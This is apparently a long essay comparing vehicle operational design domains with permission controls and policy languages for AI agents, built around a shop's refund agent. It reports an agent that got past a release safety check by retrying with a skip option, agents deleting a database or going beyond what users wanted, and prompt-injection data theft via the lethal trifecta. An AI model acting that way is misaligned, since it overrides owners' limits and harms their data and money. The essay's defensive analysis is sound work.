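Codex's network filter similarly applies only if the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes it as an allowlist that starts empty, but the filter is off by default. Commands start with no network access, but a user who turns access on without also turning on the filter gives them unrestricted access.

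### "Ask" as a third answer

ASAM requires every situation to be either inside or outside the ODD, and the language must convert uncertain or "fuzzy" cases into one or the other. Rules for agents have a third option, which is to let a person decide at the time of the call.

A Level 3 car also asks a person to step in, but that person then has to drive. When Claude Code asks for permission, the person only approves or refuses one action, and the agent continues the task. A closer equivalent would be a car that stopped at the edge of a flooded road and asked its passenger whether to drive through.

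Asking is useful for limits that the author cannot settle in advance. The shop's owner may not know whether she wants to refund a regular customer whose kettle broke on day 31. But somebody still has to choose a default for when nobody replies. In "don't ask" mode, the harness refuses every action it would otherwise ask about. In auto mode, Claude Code hands the decision back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if there is no person to ask.

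### What each default costs

Asking for approval only protects people if they read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These figures alone do not prove that people have stopped paying attention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they do read some things, though they may reject a plan because they want a different one.

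An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

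Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting the classifier. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so a developer with her own database at risk would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers' lack of a stake does not explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although those who got that far may also have been the quickest to click.

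Frequent prompts also lead people to replace the makers' cautious default with broader permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are so broad that they have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without approval. Under its standard settings, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the current project without asking, because the sandbox keeps it from writing elsewhere or using the network. The number of remaining prompts depends on how often the work needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

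Automatic approval removes most of the remaining prompts. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad action. In an early test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

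Evidence from live use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The risk of letting everything run depends heavily on the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With no approval checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in 0.09% of attempts on average, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03%. An automatic reviewer reduced these rates to zero and 5.83%. The test provides little evidence about the damage agents cause by being overeager, with no attacker involved.

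### Why lists of forbidden commands stay incomplete

Allowing every shell command except a few dangerous ones is the least reliable way to limit an agent, though a user tired of approval prompts might prefer it. A shell accepts any text, and the same deletion or upload can be written in a great many ways, so an agent can get around the list with any form its author missed. The agent does not have to be malicious to do this. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

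Anthropic states that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, Claude Code sets aside allow rules known to be dangerously broad when a user enters auto mode, but Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

The makers compensate by having their products apply allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. Claude Code runs joined commands without asking only if every part is allowed, but a deny rule applies if any part matches it. It ignores an allow rule covering every tool on every server but accepts an equally broad deny rule. When Codex cannot safely split a script into separate commands, it treats the script as a single unit, so permission for one harmless command inside it is not enough to run the script. If Codex's automatic reviewer crashes or runs out of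 time, the action under review does not run. These are all fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because a mistake in reading a rule is more likely to block an action than to allow it.

The refund agent doesn't need a shell, so its owner can avoid the problem. She can allow its four tools by name and have the harness refuse every other call, including calls to tools her suppliers haven't built yet. Refunds above £100 can go to her for approval, and if there are only two or three a day, she will probably read each request.

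## Separate limits and limits that depend on each other

Most limits in the shop owner's envelope apply independently. A refund to the wrong card is outside the envelope however small it is, and so is a refund on last year's order. Some limits make sense only in combination, and the vehicle standards show how easily a specification can omit them.

Khastgir writes one example ODD both as a checklist and as text. The checklist marks motorways, A-roads and B-roads "yes" and minor roads "no". The text repeats this and ends with an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." The checklist has no place for the exception, so anyone who reads only the checklist will think the car can use motorways in any weather. Khastgir concedes that a table is easy to complete but may not capture dependencies between attributes.

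Khastgir allows authors to define such dependencies in a prescribed format, whereas ISO requires them to. Both give the example of a top speed that falls from 70 to 40 in rain, in miles per hour in Khastgir and kilometres per hour in ISO.

### What a checklist cannot express

If a checklist allows a set of values Sᵢ for each attribute Aᵢ, the ODD is the product S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, which contains every combination of one allowed value per attribute. Conditional limits can describe any subset of the operational domain, including those that are not products.

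A product contains every mixture of its own members. If a checklist allows dry motorways and wet A-roads, then "motorway" is on its list of roads and "rain" is on its list of weather, so it also allows wet motorways. Khastgir's exception forbids exactly that combination:

| Road | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A-road | Allowed | Allowed |
| B-road | Allowed | Allowed |

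The text version allows five of the six combinations. A safe checklist must exclude wet motorways, so it has to drop either "motorway" or "rain". Dropping "motorway" leaves 2 × 2 = 4 combinations and dropping "rain" leaves 3 × 1 = 3, so the best safe checklist keeps four of the five. This count treats all combinations as equally useful, but the maker of a motorway feature would probably rather drop "rain" and keep the three dry combinations.

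The speed example has the same structure. The allowed set is {dry} × [0, 70] together with {rain} × [0, 40]. A safe checklist can cap the speed at 40 km/h in all weather, or it can allow 70 km/h and exclude rain. Neither option contains the other, so the manufacturer has to choose between giving up speeds above 40 km/h in dry weather and giving up driving in rain.

Authors can avoid the problem by writing several checklists, such as one for dry weather and one for rain. This always works for a finite set of combinations, because each combination can have its own checklist if necessary. Two checklists are easy to manage, but the number can grow quickly when several limits depend on each other.

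### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Agents also have properties that are much more dangerous together than apart. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use that content to instruct it to fetch the private data and send it to him. In one of Willison's examples, an agent using GitHub's MCP server could read both private code repositories and public issue reports, which an attacker can file. It could then publish what it found in the private repositories in a proposed code change.

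Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison and a similar rule for the Chromium browser, extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

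A new session starts with an empty context window, which holds the text the model can take into account. Meta says an agent should not run autonomously if it needs all three properties in one session. A person has to approve its actions, or the builder has to find another reliable check.

Each property is either present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations, and the rule allows seven of them. A safe checklist has to ban one property outright, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of the other two. For n properties that are dangerous only when all of them are present, the rule allows 2ⁿ − 1 combinations and the best checklist allows 2ⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, the checklist excludes close to half of the combinations the rule allows.

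Three of Meta's hypothetical agents each give up a different property:

| Agent | What it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Acting or communicating freely | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent cannot open web addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | Sensitive access | Its browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Untrustworthy input | A filter checks who wrote the data it reads |

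If a company wrote one checklist for all three of its agents, it would have to ban the same property for each, and at least two of the agents would probably stop being useful.

The refund agent has all three properties. It reads emails from anybody, looks up customers' orders, and sends money and replies. One of Meta's suggestions is to let an email agent write only to trusted recipients, but the address on an order is not a trusted one, because the customer may be the attacker. The owner could instead make the order tool return only the email sender's orders. The agent could then reveal little that the sender did not already know. It could still pay a dishonest customer up to £100, so under a strict reading of the rule, the owner would have to approve every refund.

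### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta could add an exception for that pair, but the rule would then no longer be as simple.

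Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it is private. An agent without access to sensitive systems could therefore make changes only in places such as an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced the label "safe" with "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule's effect then depends on which systems an owner counts as sensitive. A payment interface may hold little private data, so if the shop's owner thought only of privacy, she could let an agent read strangers' emails and pay out money while believing she had followed the rule.

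Meta accepts that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, the deletion of PocketOS's database required no hostile text. An agent with only sensitive access and the ability to change things could have done it, and the rule permits that combination.

Another objection is that many useful agents need all three properties, so the rule requires a person to approve their actions. Meta concedes that approval would be disruptive or ineffective for some work, such as a background process. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts also suggests that adding a person does not necessarily add much protection.

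The case for the rule is that nobody can yet rely on a model to resist every attack. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of them had almost never succeeded. Newer models resist better, and Anthropic's latest withstood nearly all the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test. But a determined attacker can keep changing the text until an attack works.

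The rule can also miss a danger that arises between agents. In an example from *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), one agent reads untrusted email, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments. Each agent may comply on its own, but the team has all three properties. Checking agents one at a time misses this combination, just as a checklist that treats road type and weather separately fails to exclude wet motorways. The paper's checker instead draws a graph of the agents and the routes text can take between them, then follows untrusted text along those routes. Passing on less text can sometimes fix the problem, since the other agents may not need the full email.

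### What conditions cost

Ten attributes with three values each have 30 values in total but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A checklist puts every combination of its allowed values inside the ODD, so engineers still have to test combinations. Conditional limits can exclude dangerous combinations, but each condition adds boundaries that engineers also have to test.

In the speed example, they have to test the car at 70 km/h in the dry and at 40 km/h in rain. They also have to test what happens when rain starts while the car is travelling at 65 km/h, since the car is then outside its ODD even though its speed hasn't changed. To stay inside the ODD, the ADS would have to slow the car before it reaches the rain.

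ISO also requires engineers to compare the test scenarios with the ODD and analyse how much of it the tests cover. The result depends heavily on whether they count individual conditions or combinations of conditions. If an ODD includes motorways, A-roads and B-roads in wet and dry weather, tests on a dry motorway, a wet A-road and a dry B-road cover every road type and both kinds of weather, but only three of the six combinations. They would not reveal a problem that occurs only on wet motorways.

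Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values. For the three risky properties in Meta's rule, four tests are enough, one with none of the properties and one with each pair of them. No test has all three properties, which is the only combination the rule forbids. Covering every pair can therefore miss a limit that involves three attributes.

ASAM's *OpenODD* concept paper lists better measures of coverage among users' needs. Its example is a safety engineer who wants to measure how much of the ODD the scenarios cover and estimate the remaining risk from the scenarios left out. This is a requirement for a future tool, so it provides no evidence about how many combinations are enough.

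ASAM also describes a test engineer who wants to check whether an ODD is "well-formed and non-contradictory". Separate lists are easy to check, because they conflict only if one of them is empty. Conditions can conflict in less obvious ways. "No motorways in rain" and "only motorways after dark" are each reasonable, but together they leave the car nowhere to drive on a rainy night. A reader might notice this conflict between two rules but would probably miss it among forty. Software can search for such conflicts, although the search time can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

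Long lists of conditions are also hard to read. ISO says that a driver or dispatcher must be able to understand the ODD, and ASAM wants to keep its core language simple enough for people who don't specialize in computer languages. It therefore seems best to start with separate lists and add a condition only where the lists would allow something dangerous or forbid too much that is useful. Khastgir's text version does this with a single exception at the end. Meta's rule is also short enough for an owner to remember.

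### Limits that depend on earlier events

Most conditions in an ODD describe the present moment. A car that was outside its ODD during a morning snowstorm can be inside it again by the afternoon. ISO allows a few conditions that depend on the recent past, such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", for which the ADS has to record when the heavy rain began. Khastgir recommends averaging wind speed over two to ten minutes, so his wind limits also depend on recent measurements.

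An agent's earlier steps can matter for much longer. Refunding £35 for a cracked kettle is wrong if the agent has already refunded it. Twenty refunds of £90 are each within the £100 limit, but together they cost the shop £1,800. An email to an outside address may be harmless at the start of a session but dangerous after the agent has read a hostile message and a customer's record.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a general model of a checker with memory. Let sₖ be the state at step k, meaning the facts that matter to the rules, and let tₖ be the tool call that the agent proposes. The checker calculates the state that would follow:

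s′ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ)

A rule Π then gives "allow" or "block" for s′. On "allow", the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. On "block", the checker keeps sₖ and returns the reason to the agent. Suppose the shop's owner limits refunds to £500 a day and the agent has already refunded £460. The checker would allow a £35 refund, bringing the total to £495, but would block a £60 refund, which would bring it to £520, and leave the total at £460.

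The amount of memory depends on the limit:

| Limit | What the checker has to remember |
|---|---|
| No refund above £100 | Nothing |
| No refund before looking up the order | Which orders the agent has looked up |
| No refund above the price on the order | The price that the database returned |
| No more than £500 refunded today | A running total, reset at midnight |
| No more than £500 refunded in any 24 hours | The amount and time of each refund in that period |
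| No more than two risky properties in a session | Three yes-or-no flags |

The flags let a harness apply Meta's rule to what the agent has done instead of to the tools it has. The harness sets one flag when the agent reads an outside email, another when it opens a customer's record, and another when it sends or changes something. It refuses any call that would set the last remaining flag, or asks a person first. The agent can start with all its tools and lose access to some as the session goes on.

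Meta describes a switch of this kind, in which an agent begins with internet access and loses the ability to communicate when it moves on to internal systems. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system with a sensitivity level that can only rise during a session. The system makes three checks before each call and ends the session if any of them fails.

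Starting a new session clears the flags but not the agent's case notes, which may contain text from a hostile email. The harness would therefore have to store the flag with the notes file as well as with the session.

The checker's memory must also be stored where the agent cannot alter it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps this record in the layer that enforces the rules, and it does not rely on an agent's unsupported account of where data came from when deciding whether a call may run. Because the record covers several agents, the system can detect when one agent tries to send a sensitive value that another agent read.

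### Results from systems with memory

Rules about order are the simplest to test. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that stores a trace of every call, its result and the relevant state of the tools. Agent-C checks whether adding the proposed call to the trace would break the rules. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

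The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent with a different safeguard looked up and disclosed the order without confirming who she was. Agent-C's rule first requires a successful identity check showing that the customer owns the order. Another customer demanded a refund to PayPal instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this despite written instructions not to, while Agent-C compared the payment method with the order record and blocked the refund.

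Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Agent-C raised both figures to 100%. Because Agent-C blocks whatever breaks its rules and the score measures compliance with those same rules, a perfect score is expected and does not show that the rules were right. With Agent-C, the agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, 75.2% instead of 71.8% for Claude and 70.6% instead of 66.1% for GPT-5, so the checks did not make them less useful.

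Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a more flexible approach at Google. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and writes a pattern of permitted tool calls, with conditions on their inputs. If the user asks the agent to refund someone who sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. The checker records where the agent is in the pattern and stores the results used in later conditions.

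Sometimes the checker has to track more than one interpretation of an agent's calls. If an agent with two errands searches the inbox twice, for example, the checker cannot determine at first which search belongs to which errand, so it keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and examined whether the policy would permit any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools written for each task:

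| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, short tasks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, smaller sample, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is much larger on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, which a tool list has to allow. However, the tool list did not cover the inputs to each call or the history, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from memory. Over four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as a message's contents, and rules about sequences cannot check that meaning.

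Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed and had a larger effect on how long tasks took. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. For example, one policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy.

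A limit on a running total is harder to enforce when several agents work at once. Suppose the shop has refunded £460 of its £500 daily limit, and two agents each propose a £30 refund at the same moment. Each refund is checked separately and would bring the total to £490, so both go through and the shop pays out £520. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this "stale authorization", because the facts behind a decision changed before the action took place.

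Peng and Wu tested 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by a payment let through about 79 on average. A version that used Cedar, a language for access rules, let through about 81, because the total it received with each request could be out of date before the money moved. Their own system, MasuGate, let through exactly 50 by tying the check to the payment.

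An ordinary database transaction also let through exactly 50, so the solution requires nothing specific to AI. MasuGate's advantage is that changing the rules does not require rewriting the payment code. Five sample changes altered 4 lines of trusted code, compared with 22 when the rules were part of that code. These were controlled tests without a language model, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often real agents collide.

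Human approval makes the delay longer. A £90 refund might be within the daily limit when the request arrives at ten but over it by the time the owner approves it at lunch. MasuGate can check the total again when she approves, or it can reserve the £90 while the request waits. In a test where other transfers competed for the same budget, rechecking prevented overspending but invalidated every waiting approval, while reservations preserved them all.

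A reservation would also help with the slow payment interface. The harness could reserve £35 before it sends the refund, and release the money only when the payment company confirms that the refund failed.

Exceeding some totals is only a rough sign of trouble. *RATION* (2026) blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit. When an agent exceeds a threshold for normal behaviour, the system holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. Raising the threshold avoids constant interruptions, but after five of them it is about 7.6 times its original value. The shop's owner could use such a threshold for the number of orders the agent looks up, but her daily refund total should have an explicit limit.

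*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several other systems of this kind and notes that they enforce dependencies between calls only when the monitor observes those calls. If an employee issues refunds by hand on the payment company's website, a total that counts only the agent's calls will be too low. The harness would do better to read the day's total from the payment company's records and add any refunds still in progress.

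## Machine-readable domain languages and agent policy languages

The shop owner's limits exist only as a table and a few sentences. Before a harness can apply them, somebody has to write them in a form that a program can read and that gives one answer in every case. Vehicle engineers have built languages for describing operational design domains, and security engineers have built languages for deciding whether a program may do something. These two kinds of language overlap a good deal, but each can express things that the other leaves out.

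### OpenODD's model and its file formats

ASAM divides the work between two standards by intended reader. ISO 34503 gives people a structured form of ordinary language, while OpenODD is mainly for computers, though people should still be able to read it.

The core of OpenODD 1.0.0 is a data model that specifies what an ODD description contains and how its parts relate, regardless of file format. In this model, ASAM separates taxonomies, which define concepts such as rain or road type, from modular rules, which include or exclude particular conditions.

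This separation lets manufacturers use their own vocabulary. Volkswagen has an elaborate taxonomy, and Iggulden reported that Richter described OpenODD at the Munich seminar as a "taxonomy-agnostic, modular model". As a result, two valid OpenODD files may have no terms in common. A program can read both, but it can't compare them until someone works out, for example, that one company's "drizzle" covers the same rainfall rates as another's "light rain". ASAM is working with SAE on a taxonomy standard, J3259, which might help.

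According to *Define an ODD Module*, the guide to an editor built for OpenODD, the user writes a module by adding sections that include or exclude conditions, choosing "and" or "or" for each section, and picking attributes from an imported taxonomy. One module can contain another. *YAML Generation in OpenODD DSL* explains that the editor writes taxonomies and modules to separate files. The editor exports every condition in an active module, even those the user has switched off, so the exported ODD may differ from the one the user intended.

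Authors can write the same model in YAML, a table or OpenSCENARIO DSL. YAML is plain text with indented names and values. Spreadsheets and other tables suit people who prefer to fill in rows. OpenSCENARIO DSL is ASAM's language for test scenarios, and engineers can use it to describe both a test and its ODD. Software can translate an OpenODD description from one format to another.

ASAM's earlier concept paper gives more detail about the logic, but its examples are proposals that the released standard may handle differently. It wrote each example in two candidate syntaxes. This is the rule against motorways in rain, first in the syntax based on OpenSCENARIO and then in the other:

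```
keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)

SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain
```

The second syntax works like a database query. The author's statements form the search condition, and the ODD is the set of all situations that match it.

Both syntaxes are exact, but an author can still enter the wrong number. In one example, ASAM defines "too cold" as below 20°C in the text and the first syntax, but as below −20°C in the second. A program would accept either value, though the first would keep the car from driving on a mild spring day and the second would let it drive in a hard frost.

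Some of these ideas predate OpenODD. *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) presents the formal half of a two-level language. As Rabe describes it, the upper level is structured natural language for regulators and system engineers, with statements that include, exclude or set conditions. The lower level adds formal operators, such as those for adding scenarios to an ODD or removing them. It also lets a component's maker control how companies may use the component in larger systems. An agent's owner might welcome that feature because she rents her model from someone else.

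*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) defines ODDs in another language, Pkl. It requires the language to accommodate changing taxonomies and help check whether a test scenario stays within the ODD. The approach supports only restrictive definitions.

### A snow-covered parking space in logic

Once an ODD is in a formal language, software can check a situation against it. Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD to do this for ODDs written in YAML. It translates them into the input format of an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of logical statements all true ("satisfiable") or proves that no such values exist ("unsatisfiable"). Engineers previously did the translation by hand, which was slow and prone to error.

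Their example is a parking assistant whose ODD has three modules:

- **Supported:** the parking lot is longer than 12 metres, and it is on a curve.
- **Unsupported:** the surface has a puddle or is covered in snow, and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane.
- **Overall:** the supported module is true, and the unsupported module is false.

The whole ODD is S ∧ ¬U (S and not U), where S is the supported module and U is the unsupported one.

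The current operational domain (COD) in the example is a snow-covered 13-metre lot on a curve, on the shoulder. VeriODD turns each fact into a statement, adds the statement that the overall module is true, and passes them all to a solver called Z3. The lot is long enough and on a curve, so S is true. The surface is snowy and the location is the shoulder, so U is also true, which makes S ∧ ¬U false. Z3 therefore returns "unsatisfiable", meaning the car is outside its ODD.

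The same snowy lot would be inside the operational design domain if it were away from the shoulder and the lane, because the unsupported module applies only when both the surface and the location are bad. The result also depends on which module the user checks. If the user checks only the supported module, Z3 returns "satisfiable" for the same situation.

VeriODD can also check an ODD without a current situation. An "unsatisfiable" result then means that the rules contradict each other. This check would miss the clash between "no motorways in rain" and "only motorways after dark", because both rules can be satisfied in daylight. To detect it, an engineer would have to add rain and darkness as facts.

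When facts are missing, a "satisfiable" result means only that the car *could* be inside its ODD. If the car cannot determine its location and the description omits it, the solver can pick any location the ODD allows and report "satisfiable". A stricter check would combine the known facts with the negation of the ODD. If that combination is unsatisfiable, no value of the missing fact could put the car outside its ODD. Neither of the checks that Rafie and colleagues describe does this.

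The translation also drops the units. The ODD specifies 12 m, the current situation gives 13 without a unit, and the generated code compares two whole numbers. If a system reported length in centimetres, a lot 50 cm long would pass the check.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests, each comparing a translation with the expected output, and also tried VeriODD on confidential material from a car manufacturer. They measured its speed on 10 to 5,000 situations, using one ODD with six variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected, because the tool started a new solver for each one. Testing two sizes of ODD shows little about how complicated rules affect the time. The unit tests show that the translator works as its makers expected, but they don't test whether an ODD matches what a vehicle can do. VeriODD also does not yet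 fully follow OpenODD's YAML format.

### How a policy engine decides a request

Policy languages come from access control, where a program decides whether a user may open a file or change a record. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, describes each request in four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds any other facts, such as the amount of a refund.

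Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* gives an example policy that permits a logged-in user to call a refund tool through a particular gateway if the user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below 200. Cedar denies a request for exactly 200 if no other policy permits it.

Cedar policies either permit or forbid. A request r goes ahead if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does:

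allow(r) = (p₁(r) ∨ p₂(r) ∨ …) ∧ ¬(f₁(r) ∨ f₂(r) ∨ …)

Here each p is a "permit" policy, each f is a "forbid" policy, and ∨ means "or". With no policies, Cedar denies everything. Since "forbid" always overrides "permit", the order of the policies doesn't matter, unlike in Claude Code and Docker, where the result can depend on which list the harness checks first.

According to AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Cedar policies have no loops and cannot read files or use the network, so they are quick to evaluate and safe to run even if the person who wrote them is untrustworthy.

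Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent, is more flexible than Cedar. It receives the request as a structured document with whatever fields the developer chooses, which can include principal, action, resource and context. A Rego policy can return more than a yes or no, such as a list of the limits that a refund breaks. The developer also has to decide how the rules combine and write denial by default into the policy, whereas Cedar denies by default automatically.

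Cedar is probably better for an owner who wants "forbid" to have a fixed, predictable meaning, while a company that already keeps complicated rules in structured documents may prefer Rego.

### Policy languages for agents

AWS made its policy service for agents generally available on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against Cedar policies. The policies are separate from the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without modifying the agent. They have no effect on calls that bypass the gateway, in the way that the PocketOS agent's call bypassed Railway's safer tools.

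AgentCore evaluates ordinary Cedar policies against each request separately. AWS has since added Dogwood, a language that embeds Cedar and allows rules that also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session (AWS, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*).

Researchers have designed policy languages for agents from scratch. *Progent* (2025), by Shi, He and colleagues, lets a developer allow or forbid individual tool calls according to their inputs, choose what happens when a call is refused, and update the policy as the task proceeds. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it cut the share of successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while largely preserving the agents' ability to do their tasks.

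*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is closer to the vehicle standards because it was tested on automated vehicles as well as software agents. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person to inspect the action. Rules written by people took milliseconds to check and prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code. They also stopped every hazardous action in tests with household robots and kept the automated vehicles within the traffic laws tested.

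These results show that small, explicit rules can stop many attacks and accidents on benchmarks whose dangers the authors knew about. A shop's mailbox will contain dangers that nobody has listed, and a rule will protect against an unexpected email only if it restricts the action that email would cause.

### One refund limit in both forms

In a YAML form like VeriODD's, with a taxonomy of her own, the shop's owner could write her limit on refunds like this:

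```
refund_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    refund_amount: <= 100 GBP
    days_since_delivery: <= 30
    paid_with_this_card: true
```

In Cedar, the same limit could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Shop::Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Shop::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Shop::System::"payment-interface"
)
when {
  context.amount_in_pence <= 10000 &&
  context.days_since_delivery <= 30 &&
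  context.card == context.card_that_paid
};
```

If the agent refunds the cracked kettle to the original card, the situation is inside the first description, and Cedar permits the request under the second. A refund of £120 fails under both.

Both versions could wrongly allow a refund for a kettle that has not arrived. If the kettle is due next Tuesday, the number of days since delivery could be negative, which is below the 30-day limit. Each version needs a further condition that the number is zero or more.

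In both cases, another program has to supply the facts. The harness must look up the delivery date and the original card in the order database, because an agent that filled in these values itself could repeat a dishonest customer's false claims.

Cedar skips any policy that it cannot evaluate, so the effect of a missing fact depends on the type of policy. If the delivery date is missing, Cedar skips the "permit" policy above and denies the refund by default. But if the owner had permitted all refunds and written a separate "forbid" for orders older than 30 days, Cedar would skip the "forbid" and allow the refund. She can prevent this by having Cedar validate her policies against a list of the available facts, or by using the "permit" for any condition that depends on a fact that might be missing.

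### What each form leaves out

The YAML version does not specify which agent is acting or which tool it is using. If the owner gave a second agent a limit of £500, she would need a second specification, just as two features of one car need two ODDs. In Cedar, she could add another policy with a different principal.

An ODD also covers everything the system does. If the payment interface becomes slow, the whole refund agent is outside its envelope, even if it is only reading an email. A policy can block refunds and still let the agent read. For each tool a, let Pₐ be the set of situations in which the policy permits calling that tool. Each Pₐ looks like a small ODD, and a policy for four tools contains four of them.

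But a policy engine decides only when it receives a request. If the order database goes offline at two in the morning, a program that compares the current situation with an operating envelope can alert the owner straight away, while a policy engine does nothing until the agent next tries to use a tool. That is soon enough for many limits, since an agent that calls no tools can't send any money, but in this case the owner would lose hours in which she could have fixed the database.

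AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples of rules that a policy cannot express. One is that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest, which doesn't specify an action or input to check. Another is to redact a Social Security number before storing a note, because the engine can block the storage but cannot edit the note.

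Some gaps are specific to one language. Dogwood cannot look up the day of the week or a holiday calendar, so a Dogwood policy cannot deny wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays. With plain Cedar, a harness could check the date and include "bank holiday" among the facts in the request.

ASAM's concept paper instead lets an ODD call outside functions. In one example, the ODD gets the current speed limit from an external program and keeps the car below 95% of it. An ODD could check a holiday calendar in the same way. But a solver cannot examine the outside program, so it can prove little about limits that depend on it. Cedar is less expressive partly to keep such proofs possible.

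Both kinds of language leave little room for uncertainty. ASAM's concept paper allows optional statements about probability but still requires every situation to be classified as inside or outside the ODD. AWS's policy against Social Security numbers refuses a filing if a classifier detects one with a confidence of at least 0.2. The policy's author can change that threshold, but the policy still either allows or refuses each filing.

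The most important thing a policy leaves out is what the agent is good at. An owner can permit an agent to answer emails in Welsh whether or not the model understands Welsh, so she still needs tests to show that it can do so competently.

### Comparing a vehicle with a city

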